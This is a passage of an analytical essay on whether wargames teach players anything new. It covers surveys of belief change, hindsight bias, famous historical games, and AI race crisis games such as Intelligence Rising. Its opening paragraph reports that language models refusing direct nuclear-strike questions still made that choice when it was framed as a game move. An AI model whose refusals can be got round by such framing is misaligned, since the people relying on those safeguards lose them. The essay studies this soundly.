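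Even a single model may act as a different player when the language of the prompt changes. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models played a crisis game with the same earlier moves and only the prompt's language varied. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine made a choice when the same decision was a move in the game. The game therefore produced answers that direct questions did not, but the likely reason is that developers train models to refuse such questions, which is quite different from a person having tacit knowledge.

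### Bias, or a fact about who decides?

Suppose the ministry's 40-point gap between diplomats and naval officers is real. Cabinets also contain diplomats and officers, and real crises may turn out differently depending on who is in charge. If so, the gap is one of the most useful things the ministry could learn, even though a sceptic would say that each group acted out the habits of its profession and that the game revealed nothing about the strait.

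If the ministry knew how likely each group was to make the decisions, it could use the gap in a forecast. Say there is a 70 per cent chance that diplomats would control the response to a survey ship and a 30 per cent chance that naval officers would. The chance of restraint is then 0.7 × 82 + 0.3 × 42, or 70 per cent. This assumes that real diplomats and officers would behave like the ones in the game, which the game can't show. To check that, the ministry would need to look at how such people had acted in past crises.

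Whether this gap is a bias or useful evidence depends on whose decisions the game is meant to represent. If Schneider is right about the South American officers, they would be poor stand-ins for the leaders of an established nuclear power. They might be better stand-ins for the leaders of a country that had just acquired nuclear weapons, and the NATO players' caution would be misleading in that case.

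Changing the players also doesn't show whether playing the game reveals more than asking them what they would do. The table would look the same whether or not the naval officers had correctly predicted their own behaviour beforehand.

A single run can't show whether the result depends on who plays. If a group of diplomats plays once and keeps the peace, the reason may be their training, the scenario or luck. Playing again with the same diplomats helps to rule out luck, but it doesn't show what other players would have done.

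One game with each group isn't enough either. In the survey-ship scenario, the chance that the diplomats show restraint and the officers don't is 0.82 × 0.58, or about 48 per cent. Both games would end the same way 45 per cent of the time, and only the officers would show restraint 8 per cent of the time. By the usual statistical standards, the ministry would need roughly 23 games with each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 40-point player effect, and about 2,000 games with each scenario to have the same chance of detecting the 4-point scenario effect.

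## Do players leave with beliefs they did not hold before?

Replaying a game with other people shows whether its results depend on who plays, but not whether playing changed anyone's beliefs. To find that out, somebody has to ask the players the same questions before and after the game. Players are better informed if they now give the right answer to a checkable question, such as how far a frigate can sail in a day. If one of Arden's officials raises her estimate of the chance of war from 10 to 30 per cent, she has changed her mind, but the new estimate isn't necessarily better.

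Perla and McGrady (2011) theorize in *Why Wargaming Works* that games change people by giving them a synthetic experience, closer to living through events than to reading about them. Someone reading a novel believes the story for a moment and then discounts it, partly because they can't act on it. Players have to act on the story and defend their actions to others, which makes it harder to discount. They also make up much of the story themselves, so they feel responsible for how it turns out. They know afterwards that none of it happened, but the feelings stay with them and affect how they act later. Perla and McGrady say this power works "for good or ill", because players can absorb a false premise in the same way.

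Perla and McGrady give the example of Dark Winter, a two-day American game about a smallpox attack, held in June 2001. They think its designers set the infection rate far too high by assuming that each infected person would infect ten others. Former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, later told Congress that the game had convinced him the country was unprepared. He may have been right, but the game was poor evidence, because an outbreak that infectious would have overwhelmed almost any health system. Other exercises then applied some of the same assumptions to different diseases.

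The theory has only modest support. Perla and McGrady cite an experiment in which students who read a suspenseful account of how George Washington became president took longer to confirm that he did than students who read a plain account. They admit that this "doesn't prove much", and the experiment tested a text, not a game. They also describe how President Clinton became alarmed about biological terrorism after reading a thriller, *The Cobra Event*, which suggests that a good novel can change a leader's mind too.

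### Tests before and after play

Few researchers have tested wargame players before and after a game, and fewer have included a comparison group. One study that did both comes from the U.S. Naval War College, where instructors between 2021 and 2023 could add a board game called War at Sea to their teaching on naval campaigns such as the 1944 Battle of Leyte Gulf. About half of the 17 seminars used it. Rosen and Kerr (2024) report in *Wargaming Preferences* that students did better on objective test questions about Leyte Gulf after the game than before it, and better than students who hadn't played.

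The players were better informed, but the game may not be the only reason. Planning, playing and discussing it took six hours on top of the usual lessons, and six more hours of lectures might have worked as well. The instructors also chose whether to use the game, so the two groups may have had different kinds of teacher. The faculty already knew the answers to the test, so a sceptic can easily accept this kind of learning.

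Rosen and Kerr also asked students how they liked to learn. The share of players who put activities like wargames among their top three methods rose from 40 to 77 per cent, while the other students' views hardly changed. All 35 players answered both surveys, but only 27 of the 63 other students did. This result doesn't show that players changed their minds about war, only about wargames as a way to learn. Players also tended to agree that the game had changed their opinion of Japan's plan at Leyte Gulf, but the survey didn't ask whether they now thought it stronger or weaker.

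A much larger study concerns World Climate, a role-play in which delegations negotiate emissions cuts and a computer model shows how much warming would follow. In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) surveyed participants at 39 sessions in eight countries. Of the 2,042 participants, 42 per cent gave usable answers both before and after. The share who understood how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere rose from 33 to 50 per cent, a gain of 0.35 standard deviations. Feelings of urgency rose by 0.38 standard deviations and the intention to act by 0.28.

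Participants who came to feel more urgency also tended to become more willing to act, but those who learned more did not. So a game can make people more willing to act regardless of how much they learn. The study had no comparison group, and each session began with a talk about climate change, so some of the gains may have come from the talk.

In *Education from inside the bunker*, Waddington, Thomas and colleagues report a randomised experiment with 141 students. About half played Defcon, a computer game about nuclear war, for 60 to 75 minutes. The rest read news articles about nuclear weapons for 45 minutes. Before and after, everyone rated 12 statements on a five-point scale. The readers' answers changed significantly on ten statements and the players' on six.

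Some of these changes may reflect the wording, because Waddington and colleagues rephrased the statements for the second survey. But both groups saw the same wording, so comparing the groups is safer. On a scale from 12 to 60, concern about nuclear weapons and nuclear power rose by 3.8 points among the readers and 2.9 among the players. Waddington and colleagues call this difference statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the test statistic they report, F = 2.04, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16. The results suggest that an hour of play changed attitudes about as much as a folder of articles did. This doesn't fit Perla and McGrady's expectation that games affect people more deeply than reading does, but their theory is mainly about role-play with other people, and these students played a tutorial on a computer.

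### What MIT's players said years later

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran nine political-military games between 1958 and 1964. *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965) reports responses from 82 of the 148 senior participants, some of whom had played six years earlier. About 70 per cent said they had learned something. Barringer and Whaley concluded that this was mostly "a reinforced and heightened awareness of things previously known". That conclusion is very close to the elicitation view.

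Barringer and Whaley's own counts don't fit that conclusion well. When they asked all 82 people what they had learned about managing crises, 31 named something striking and only five said the game had emphasised what they already knew. The conclusion seems to rest more on how Barringer and Whaley interpreted people's comments. They had no record of what anyone believed before play.

They also asked which outcomes people thought likely in imaginary crises taken from the games. This let them compare the people who had played a particular game with everyone else. The table gives six of the fourteen questions.

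| What happened in the game | Players of that game who expected it | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Civil war in Angola sets off conflict across Black Africa | 8 of 8 (100%) | 34 of 62 (55%) |
| The U.S. acts on Israel's behalf while also going to the United Nations | 5 of 7 (71%) | 13 of 56 (23%) |
| The U.S. does not try to draw Poland out of the Soviet bloc | 3 of 5 (60%) | 34 of 61 (56%) |
| China and the Soviet Union make up temporarily over Burma | 6 of 14 (43%) | 16 of 54 (30%) |
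| The U.S. and China fight a major confrontation in Vietnam | 7 of 8 (88%) | 56 of 63 (89%) |
| U.S. and Soviet forces both intervene in Iran | 0 of 8 (0%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

Barringer and Whaley found no significant differences and took this as a sign that playing a crisis doesn't narrow people's thinking about it. But they seem to have used too many degrees of freedom, a number in their statistical test that depends on the size of the table. Using too many makes real differences look like luck. By their figures, luck would produce a gap as large as the one for Angola 15 per cent of the time, and a gap as large as the one for Israel 40 per cent of the time. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives about 2 per cent for each.

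Even if these gaps are real, playing may not have caused them. MIT had invited about two-fifths of the participants as experts on a region, so the Angola game may have attracted Africa specialists who already expected the fighting to spread. A one-page questionnaire that morning would have shown what players believed before the game.

### When imagined futures add up to 158 per cent

The answers about Angola and Israel fit Levine's worry that an invented future comes to seem probable, but the answers about Iran and the results of the Defcon experiment go against it. After fighting a simulated nuclear war, Defcon players rated a real one within ten years slightly less likely than before (2.76 on the five-point scale, down from 2.88). Readers of the articles rated it more likely (3.15, up from 2.92), and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Perhaps students find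 a computer game easier to dismiss than the news.

Stronger evidence for Levine comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored political experts' forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. He tested an exercise that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, in which people imagine a wide range of futures and work out a detailed story for each. Econlib (2006) reports that his experts did this for the possible break-up of Canada and for Japan's economy. Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities added up to roughly 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent. The experts also raised their estimates for events that never happened, which made their forecasts less accurate.

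In an invented example of what goes wrong, one of Arden's officials estimates the chances of four ways the cable crisis could end, only one of which can happen. She then imagines each ending in detail and estimates again.

| Ending | Before (%) | After imagining each in detail (%) | Rescaled to total 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 60 | 60 | 38 |
| Long blockade without fighting | 20 | 40 | 25 |
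| A single clash at sea | 15 | 35 | 22 |
| War | 5 | 23 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | **158** | **100** |

If she bought a bet on each ending at the prices in the middle column, and the winning bet paid £1, she would spend £1.58 and get back £1 whatever happened. Dividing each figure by 1.58 corrects the total, but she still thinks war is three times as likely as she did before, although she has learned nothing about Brell.

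The experts who made this mistake most were "foxes" working on their own specialism. Foxes are Tetlock's name for open-minded people who draw on many ideas. "Hedgehogs", who reason from one big theory, were more inclined to scoff at odd scenarios. This is a problem for sponsors, who would want open-minded specialists in a game.

Intelligence analysts make a similar mistake. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that they were prone to unpacking effects, meaning their probabilities changed when someone split a possibility into more specific ones. Making each analyst's probabilities consistent and then combining them across analysts reduced the average error by 61 per cent.

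That remedy requires a probability for every outcome. Tetlock's experts imagined many futures, so the error was visible when their probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. A wargame usually follows one path, and if the debrief covers only the probability of war, 23 per cent looks reasonable. Perla and McGrady's proposal would make the error harder to notice. They want games to emphasise the consequences of disasters more and their probability less, because leaders too easily dismiss unlikely events. That would help a leader who had underestimated the danger but mislead one who had judged it correctly.

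### Teams that talk themselves further

Players also influence their own teammates. When people who already lean one way discuss a subject together, they tend to lean further that way afterwards, an effect called group polarisation. In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported an experiment in which French students discussed President de Gaulle, whom they generally liked, and Americans, whom they viewed less favourably. After the discussions, the students thought more highly of de Gaulle and less highly of Americans.

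One explanation is that people in such a group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Another is that nobody wants to seem less committed than the rest. Both seem likely to apply to a wargame team, since its members share a briefing and an opponent. If Arden's six officials each begin the day inclined to suspect sabotage, they may all be certain of it by lunch without learning anything more about the survey ship. A sponsor might then mistake their agreement for six separate confirmations.

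Group polarisation tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. If Arden's officials leaned towards sabotage in the morning and towards an accident in the evening, polarisation can't easily explain the change, and the sponsor has more reason to ask what they learned. But the sponsor can only tell whether this happened if somebody recorded which way the officials leaned at the start.

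### Forgetting what one used to think

Inflated probabilities and polarisation can make a game seem more instructive than it was. Hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew a result all along, can hide what players learned.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in the 1970s. In one experiment, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff told groups different endings and asked how likely each ending had been. People tended to give a higher probability to the ending they had heard, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their predictions, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events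 they thought had happened.

Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book, says that many of Tetlock's expert forecasters, too, claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly taken another course.

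Suppose a player thought before the cable game that closing the port had a 20 per cent chance of delaying the repair, and now puts the chance at 70 per cent. If she remembers her first estimate as 50, she will report that the game raised her estimate by 20 points when it raised it by 50. The bias may be weaker when the outcome is invented, since Fischhoff's subjects believed they were hearing about real events. But it could explain why MIT's players seemed to Barringer and Whaley to have learned mainly what they already knew, even if the games had taught them a good deal.

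Hindsight can also keep players from noticing that a game has inflated their probability estimates. An official who leaves thinking that war is 23 per cent likely, and believes she always thought so, has no reason to ask what changed her mind. She may present the figure at the next meeting as her long-held professional judgement.

### What to ask before the first move

A debrief is still the best source for some things, such as why Arden's players interpreted the escort as a confession. Only they can explain that, and they should do so the same day. But their testimony is poor evidence of whether the game changed their beliefs. They may overstate the change out of enthusiasm or understate it because of hindsight, and their testimony alone can't show which error is larger. Students in a Harvard physics class, in a study cited by Rosen and Kerr, misjudged their own learning. They thought they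 had learned less from active lessons, although tests showed they had learned more.

Organisers can find out whether a game changed beliefs by having everyone, including the control team, write down their beliefs before the briefing and answer the same questions after the debrief. For events such as war, participants should give a probability for every outcome, and the organiser should check that the total is 100%. The form should also include some factual questions, so that the organiser can tell who is better informed and who has only changed their mind.

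A comparison group matters too, so the ministry could randomly choose some of the invited officials to read and discuss the scenario for the same length of time without playing. If the players' average estimate of the chance of war rose from 5 to 20 per cent, and the readers' from 5 to 15, reading and discussion would account for 10 of the 15 percentage points and the game for 5. Filling in the form might make people stick to their first answers or alert them to an issue, so the ministry could have some players skip the first form and see whether they play differently.

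A form can't list possibilities its author hasn't thought of, so it also needs an open question, such as "What could stop trade in the strait?" If the member of control who later rules on the insurers wrote "insurers" in answer, the ministry knows where that finding came from. If nobody wrote it, the ministry has evidence that the idea did not come to mind before play, though a better question might have brought it out.

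## Have past games found what their players did not expect, and were they right?

Few organisers of famous wargames seem to have recorded what the players believed beforehand, so historians have to infer it from plans, memos and briefings. The best-documented cases are mostly American and military. In several of them, somebody had reached the game's main conclusion before it was played, and in others no event has tested the conclusion since.

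### Nimitz and the games at Newport

The best-known praise for wargames comes from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the U.S. Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. In 1960 he told an audience at the Naval War College that so many people had played out the war with Japan there, in so many ways, that nothing in the real war came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships. "We had not visualized those," he said, as quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Saving Nimitz's Graybook*.

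Nimitz was speaking fifteen years after the war, at the college where he had studied, so hindsight could easily have biased his account. He also claimed less than people often think. Suppose each of 100 games independently had a 5 per cent chance of including something like a particular wartime event. The chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. An officer who remembered all 100 games would rarely be surprised, but before the war he couldn't have known which of them to believe.

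The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the fleet there. *Do Wargames Impact Deterrence?* (Appleget, Kline and Wirtz, 2018) describes a similar mock attack in February 1932, when Admiral Harry Yarnell approached Hawaii from the north in bad weather and launched 152 planes from two carriers on a Sunday. Yarnell used real ships, so this was an exercise and not a wargame. American officers argued about the result and did little with it. Japanese observers also reported on it, and historians credit their reports with influencing a 1936 Japanese study that proposed opening a war in the same way.

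The college's records are better evidence than the lecture. Norman Friedman, who wrote a history of the games, explains in a Hoover Institution article that each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the navy's plan for war with Japan. Japan won the 1933 game, which Halldale's *Gaming the Wargames* (2021) calls surprising. The evaluator's comments led the Chief of Naval Operations to revise the plan, and the navy used the revised version successfully in 1943–45. This is probably the best historical example of leaders learning something both new and true from a game. But the new plan's success doesn't prove that the old one would have failed, and some of the credit may belong to the evaluator's own judgement.

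Jacquelyn Schneider, in another Hoover Institution essay, treats Nimitz's remark as part of a myth. She writes that the navy's leaders often overlooked or dismissed the games, and that the games influenced the navy mostly by teaching the officers who later ran the war. William Halsey, for example, arrived as a destroyer specialist and left wanting to train in aviation. A sceptic could accept all of this, since the faculty knew about aircraft before Halsey did.

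Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, goes further, arguing that gaming made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the US Navy's transformation. He contrasts this with Britain, whose naval college in the 1930s offered only one game and one lecture on naval aviation, and whose carriers performed less impressively in the war. But the Royal Air Force controlled British naval aviation for most of the interwar period, which may explain more of the difference than the shortage of games does.

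The Japanese navy complicates the comparison, because it also played wargames but lost the war. From September 1941 its officers gamed the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the results influenced the route and the decision to send six carriers. According to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, Japanese officers used games as evidence for plans their leaders already favoured. If so, how an organisation uses the results of its games may matter more than whether it plays them.

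### The Vietnam games of 1964

Between 1962 and 1967, the Pentagon ran ten games called Sigma about the conflict in Southeast Asia. By early 1964, American officials were debating whether to bomb North Vietnam. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that even a credible threat of bombing would make the North restrain the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, because the North now had factories to lose.

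The catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) describes a four-day game in April, with free adjudication, in which three teams of about fifteen played the United States and South Vietnam (Blue), North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (Red), and China. Ford, a CIA officer who was present, recalls in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that Blue included some firm believers in air power. Blue bombed heavily, but the North absorbed the damage and put more military pressure on the South. Blue then had to choose between a much larger war, which might bring in China, and a retreat that would harm US prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously accused the organisers of rigging the game. More senior officials played a second version in September, with a similar result.

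Blue's enthusiasts didn't expect the outcome, but other officials had already predicted it. In March, intelligence officers under Robert Johnson of the State Department had finished about two weeks' work on a study of Rostow's idea. They concluded that bombing wouldn't make the North give way and that the North would escalate in response. So a panel of experts had reached the game's main finding first, and probably at lower cost. Intelligence officers also sat on the game's teams, so some of the pessimism in its findings may have come from them.

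Kempster's newspaper report, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985), gives a different order of events. It treats the game as part of Johnson's study and dates it to late summer, which fits the September game better. But Kempster agrees that Johnson's committee had doubted from the start the case for bombing and that the game only strengthened its doubts.

In the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion of the games, Schneider suggested another source for Red's play. She said several Red players had commissioned or heard about RAND's interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, and brought those insights with them. This might be true of the September game but is unlikely for the April one. Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in Vietnam, told the same panel that RAND presented its findings after the Tonkin Gulf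 clashes of August 1964.

The games' most striking predictions concern dates. In play, American marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, and the real marines arrived on 8 March. But Ford's account makes this less impressive. At a White House meeting on 7 September 1964, officials had agreed that air attacks on the North were inevitable and would probably start "early in the new year". That month's players included the president's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could have forecast the start of the bombing from their own plans. A better forecast, reported by the Hoover Institution (2024), was that the war might require as many as 500,000 American troops. It did by the end of 1967.

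The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting protest at home. Yet two CIA officers who played in April complained to their director that the participants had "seriously underestimated" American public and congressional opinion. They also thought "facile assumptions" about the effects of bombing were widespread at the game. On both points the two officers were closer to the truth than many of the other players, and they would presumably have given the same views in an interview.

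The real bombing campaign in Vietnam bears out the games' warning about gradual bombing, but it can't show what a sudden and much heavier attack would have done. The New York Times, summarising the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history, reported that officials judged the campaign militarily ineffective within months. Supporters of bombing replied that limits on targets and a gradual build-up had given North Vietnam time to adapt. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* sets out to evaluate that argument.

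Schneider and Ganz (2024) say in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the games made CIA director John McCone and under secretary of state George Ball less confident in bombing. Ford gives reasons to doubt that the games changed either man's mind much. McCone still argued into 1965 that any US bombing of the North should be sudden and large-scale. Ball had helped study the limited effects of Allied bombing on Germany, and Johnson's report had confirmed doubts he already had. Ball did cite the game when he asked the secretary of state why they were still considering air attacks, so it at least gave him a useful argument.

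LeMay, Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the games, and Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson. Robert Johnson's study, which had reached the right answer sooner than the games had by asking experts, had no effect on policy either, according to Ford.

### Two findings that no war has tested

In the summer of 2002, the U.S. military's Joint Forces Command held a wargame called Millennium Challenge, which cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. Its commander told reporters beforehand that the game was "the key to military transformation" (quoted in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge*, 2002). He expected better information to help American commanders make better decisions.

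Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the opposing force. He knew that Red couldn't match Blue's technology, so he attacked first, with low-flying aircraft and speedboats full of explosives. Red sank nineteen ships in ten minutes according to Halldale, or sixteen according to other accounts. The controllers refloated the fleet. They then forbade Red to fire on arriving aircraft and paratroopers and made it move its air defences into the open, and Van Riper quit within a week.

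The plan was new to Blue, but Van Riper already knew it and could have described it in an interview. An interview couldn't have shown that Blue would fail to stop him. But the number of ships lost also depended on how the simulation treated their defences, and no navy has since fought the battle that Van Riper played, so nobody knows how accurate the result was.

Officially, however, the game was a success. A spokesman for the command said it had validated all the major concepts it tested, according to Wikipedia's *Millennium Challenge 2002*. The sponsor had hoped for this result, and after the restrictions on Red, the rest of the game could hardly have contradicted it. Van Riper told the *Army Times* that the event was almost entirely scripted, in an article excerpted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports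 that the command later acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained free play so that Blue would win. Anderson, who had played on the Red team, and Dilegge say in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that the command's credibility never recovered.

The senior mentor's critique also contains a much smaller discovery. The mentor, playing a Red general, hid many of his plans from the ambassador playing Red's supreme leader. He suspected that the ambassador was hiding things from him too, and what he read at the end of the exercise confirmed it. The distrust seems to have arisen during play, so neither man could have reported it beforehand. This fits the interaction view well, although it is evidence about two American players, not about any real government.

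The findings of RAND's 2014 and 2015 games on a Russian attack on Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also remain untested. Appleget and colleagues report that NATO lost quickly and consistently. RAND concluded that about seven brigades, including three heavy armoured ones, would probably deter a quick Russian seizure, at a cost of $2.7 billion a year. The Baltic governments were already calling for more American help, so they knew of the danger. The games may have added an estimate of how large a force would be enough.

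Within weeks of RAND's report, the American defence secretary requested $3.4 billion to strengthen the defence of Europe. Appleget and colleagues think the games helped inspire the request. But a budget request usually takes months to prepare, so any influence probably came from briefings before publication. Peace in the Baltic wouldn't prove the estimate right, because Russia may never have intended to attack. Russia's failure to take Kyiv in 2022 is some reason to think that Western analysts had overrated its army, but Ukraine is far larger than the Baltic states and harder to overrun.

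### When one participant already knew

Rubel's two modest examples are more credible because people could check them without trusting the game. They could check the shortfall in suppressing enemy air defences by comparing the services' spending with the plan, and the state agency's need to request federal aid formally by reading the federal rules. Rubel calls the first result "usable intelligence" because it could change budgets, and describes the second as concrete knowledge.

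The state agency could have learned the rule from a phone call to federal officials if it had known to ask. The air-defence shortfall is a better case for gaming, but an analyst with all the budgets and the assault plan could still have found it without a game. In both cases the game spread or combined knowledge that people already had. That may be enough for a sponsor. Rubel says organisations often hold games to get acquainted or to win support for an idea, and a questionnaire would serve either purpose poorly.

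The hotline between Washington and Moscow may be another case of a game spreading an idea. RAND Europe's *A focus on gaming for research*, a brochure for its gaming services, says the idea arose from a RAND game in 1961 but gives no details of the game.

Other accounts trace the idea to before 1961. Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, campaigned for a direct link during the 1960 presidential election. Gerard Smith, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff under President Eisenhower, had also proposed one. The two governments agreed to build it only in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A game in 1961 could have convinced some officials that they needed a hotline, but the idea doesn't seem to have started there.

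### Lessons that nobody used

Perla and McGrady cite a hurricane game as an example of failure. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) played it in July 2004, and it did not seem to help the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005. In the scenario, an invented storm, Pam, sent water over the levees around New Orleans. The designers already feared such a flood and wrote it into the scenario, so the players didn't discover it by playing.

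A poor response to the real storm is only indirect evidence that the players learned little. They may have learned a lot and then lacked the money, time or authority to act on it. In an earlier military game, the players did learn a lesson, but their organisation later lost it.

In 1999 General Anthony Zinni, who led the American command responsible for the Middle East, sponsored Desert Crossing, a game about what would follow the fall of Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq. Appleget and colleagues say the players came from the agencies that would have to do the work. The game indicated that removing the government might not bring stability, that neighbouring countries might exploit the disorder, and that the agencies needed to plan together before any invasion. Zinni ordered more planning but left in 2000. By the time the United States invaded in 2003, almost none of the players were still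 at the command, and many of the predicted problems followed.

Zinni, the game's sponsor, had asked the players to deal with pacification and reconstruction, so he evidently expected trouble there before play began. The game seems to have added detail to that worry.

### How new and how true

The table sorts the main findings by who believed them before play and whether they were true.

| Finding | Who believed it before play | Was it true? |
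|---|---|---|
| The navy's 1933 plan for a war with Japan needed changing | Apparently not the navy's leaders; the players' views are unknown | Probably, since the revised plan worked |
| Bombing would not make North Vietnam give way | Johnson's group and some CIA players, but not Blue's enthusiasts | Yes, for the gradual campaign that followed |
| Speedboats and aircraft could cripple an American fleet | Van Riper, but not Blue | Untested |
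| Millennium Challenge validated Blue's concepts | The sponsor hoped so | Unsupported, because controllers restricted Red |
| Russia could quickly overrun the Baltic states | The Baltic governments feared it | Untested |
| The services had neglected enemy air defences | Perhaps nobody, though each service knew its own spending | Yes |
| States must formally request federal disaster aid | Federal officials, but not the state agency | Yes |
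| Iraq might be unstable after its government fell | Zinni, at least in outline | Yes |

The table leaves out the hotline, which was a proposal and not a claim about the world, and the hurricane game, where the flood was an assumption. Only the naval plan and the air-defence shortfall could count as true findings that nobody believed before the game, and for both there is little evidence of what people believed beforehand. The Vietnam and Iraq findings were true and important, but at least one person involved had expected them.

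### The games that nobody retells

These cases are famous partly because they make good stories. In a 2014 lecture at the Naval War College, the historian Craig Symonds said Nimitz had declared that the games anticipated every event of the war except the kamikaze (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*). The remark has given the college's present-day games what Appleget and colleagues call "an enviable cachet". Fewer people promote the failures. Rubel observes that nobody has much incentive to criticise a game after investing heavily in it, and that organisational politics too often decides whether a game counts as a success.

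Secrecy hides how many games there were. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965) mentions that the Pentagon usually held games for senior or cabinet-level officials three or four times a year. At that rate, it would have held 18 to 24 during the six years of the Sigma series, as well as games for less senior staff. Most writing about these games concerns the two from 1964. The Hoover Institution's collection has original documents from only six of the ten Sigma games. The Pentagon classified Van Riper's critique of Millennium Challenge, and the command's own report took a decade to appear.

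The games missing from the public record probably aren't a random sample. Historians have little to write about when a game confirms what everyone expected, but the elicitation view predicts games of that kind. The record therefore probably makes surprising and accurate games look more common than they are. Some secret games may also have produced excellent surprises, but nobody can count them.

One sound case would refute the claim that leaders can never learn anything new from a game, and the Big Game of 1933 may be such a case. But a list of successes can't show how often this happens. Five famous successes would be a rate of 25 per cent if they came from 20 games, but only 1 per cent if they came from 500, and lucky guesses could easily explain a rate that low.

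To estimate how often games correctly find what their players did not expect, a historian would need a record of every game one organisation played over a fixed period, including the dull ones, and of what the players expected and outside experts predicted at the time. The closest case is Vietnam in 1964, where the outside experts already had the answer before play began.

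## How much of an AI crisis game's findings was settled before play?

Most AI crisis games are recent and unclassified, so their organisers could easily record what players believed beforehand, a record that historians of older wargames lack. The published accounts of the best-known games don't include those beliefs, but they do describe the scenario, the rules and the participants, so a reader can compare each finding with what went into the game.

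Schelling's argument depends on separate teams that don't know each other's plans, and not all AI crisis games have such teams. Intelligence Rising is a role-play about a race between companies and governments to build very powerful AI. RAND's Robot Insurgency puts officials and analysts in a crisis meeting, as do three exercises that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, runs a game in which one player plays the AI.

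| Game | Players in each run | Length | Runs | Separate teams with hidden plans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Usually 8–12, in four teams | About 4½ hours | 43, from 2020 to 2024 | Yes |
| Robot Insurgency | 11–14, in one committee | 2 hours | 4, in 2025 | No |
| RAND Europe's exercises | 15–20, in one cabinet | Two turns | 3 | No |
| AI Futures Project's game | About 12, one of them the AI | About 6 hours | Several | Partly, since the others may not know the AI's goals |

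### Four teams and a rulebook

In Intelligence Rising, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects on a chart of future technologies. No team knows what the others have chosen until a facilitator resolves all the moves together, and teams can keep some moves secret even then. The teams are racing towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

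The game meets Schelling's condition, but its published lessons came from expert elicitation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the three lead facilitators learned from the 43 games. Working alone, each facilitator listed answers to three questions. The facilitators then grouped and discussed the answers in a session led by a colleague who hadn't run the games. This procedure is close to the nominal groups that Graefe and Armstrong tested.

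The three facilitators acknowledge that their reflections weren't independent, because they had also helped design the game and regularly compared notes. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the games, and they mostly describe frequency with words such as "often" and "usually". The form had questions on eleven themes, including agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers, and all four of these reappear among the twelve patterns the facilitators reported.

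One of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' three questions was what policymakers need to hear about AI, which invites opinions as much as observations. For example, they say a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI, but they argue this mainly from the real markets for chips and researchers. Other lessons follow from the game's rules. They list the rules behind most of their patterns, which makes the comparison below possible.

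| Reported pattern | What the rules or rulings supplied |
|---|---|
| Governments struggle to keep up with companies | Unless governments act early, companies race ahead and create problems that governments must then deal with |
| The United States finds it harder than China to nationalise AI companies | The American team must pass extra checks, which stand for opposition in Congress or the courts |
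| Elections disrupt American policy | A dice roll decides an American election every two turns |
| Espionage is widespread | Teams have "cyber power" and secret actions, and can gain by stealing research |
| The game ends badly if several teams deploy the most advanced AI and one system is unsafe | Each team rolls separately for safety, and one failure spoils the ending |

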